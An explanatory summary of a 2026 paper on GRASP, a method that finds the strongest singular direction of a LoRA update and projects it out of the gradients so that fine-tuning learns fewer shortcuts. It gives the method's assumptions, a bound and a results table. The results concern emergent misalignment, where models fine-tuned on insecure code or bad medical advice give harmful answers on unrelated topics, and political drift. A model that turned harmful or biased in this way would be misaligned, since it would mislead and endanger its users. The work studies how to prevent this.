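If a shortcut takes up a single direction of a low-rank update, it may be possible to find and block that direction. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called GRASP, which requires no shortcut labels or balanced data.

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
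2. For each adapted weight matrix, compute the update's strongest component, $uv^{\top}$, by singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-1 parts ordered by size.
3. Discard the update and train again from the pretrained weights. At every step, subtract from the gradient $G$ the part that lies along this component.

$$G\ \leftarrow\ G-\langle G,\,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}$$

Here $\langle G,uv^{\top}\rangle$ measures how much of the gradient lies along the component. The method only prevents training from adding to what the pretrained model already stores in that direction, so it cannot remove associations learned in pretraining.

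The strongest component is the shortcut only under three assumptions. Every training example must push the weights in the same shortcut direction, though some may push harder than others. The push from the task must be spread over many directions of roughly equal strength. The shortcut's push must also be much larger than both the task's push and the random variation between examples. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect this when the pairing of shortcut and task is unlikely under the pretrained model.

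If $u_S$ and $v_S$ are the true shortcut directions, the method's estimates satisfy

$$|u^{\top}u_S|\,|v^{\top}v_S|\ \ge\ 1-\frac{2}{\rho\sqrt{r}}-\varepsilon_N$$

The left-hand side is 1 for a perfect match. The ratio $\rho$ is the average strength of the shortcut's push divided by that of the task's push, and $r$ is the number of directions over which the task's push spreads. The last term, $\varepsilon_N$, reflects random variation between examples and shrinks as the number of examples $N$ grows. If the shortcut pushes five times as hard as a task with 16 directions, the match is at least 1 − 2/(5 × 4) = 0.9 in a large dataset. If the two push equally hard and the task has four directions, the bound is 0, which is uninformative.

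The researchers ran three tests of GRASP on models that generate text. Two concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In the third, training on right-leaning financial posts shifted a model's answers on other political topics. The task scores measure how well each model learned what the data taught, including how to write vulnerable code.

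| Training data | Unwanted effect, ordinary LoRA | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary LoRA | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned answers | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned answers | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | 0.473 probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

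The percentages exclude incoherent answers. In the insecure-code test, a variant that located the shortcut direction from labelled answers was less stable than GRASP. Its share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two, apparently because the model learned the same behaviour through other directions.

The political result is weaker than it looks, because the model gave right-leaning answers with a probability of 0.336 before fine-tuning, and GRASP removed only a little more than half of the drift from that baseline. Both versions also scored well below the model's 1.69 on financial content before training.

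Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets on which their assumptions plausibly hold, but a text classifier may not meet them. In the biased Amazon data, many reviews contain neither "book" nor "movie", so they do not push the weights in a shared shortcut direction. Sentiment may also be too simple a task. If its main effect on the weights is a single contrast between praise and blame, the strongest component could be the intended feature, and GRASP would then block it. The researchers advise inspecting the component before removing it. For a classifier, one could check which texts activate it most and whether blocking it raises or lowers accuracy on a few counterexamples.
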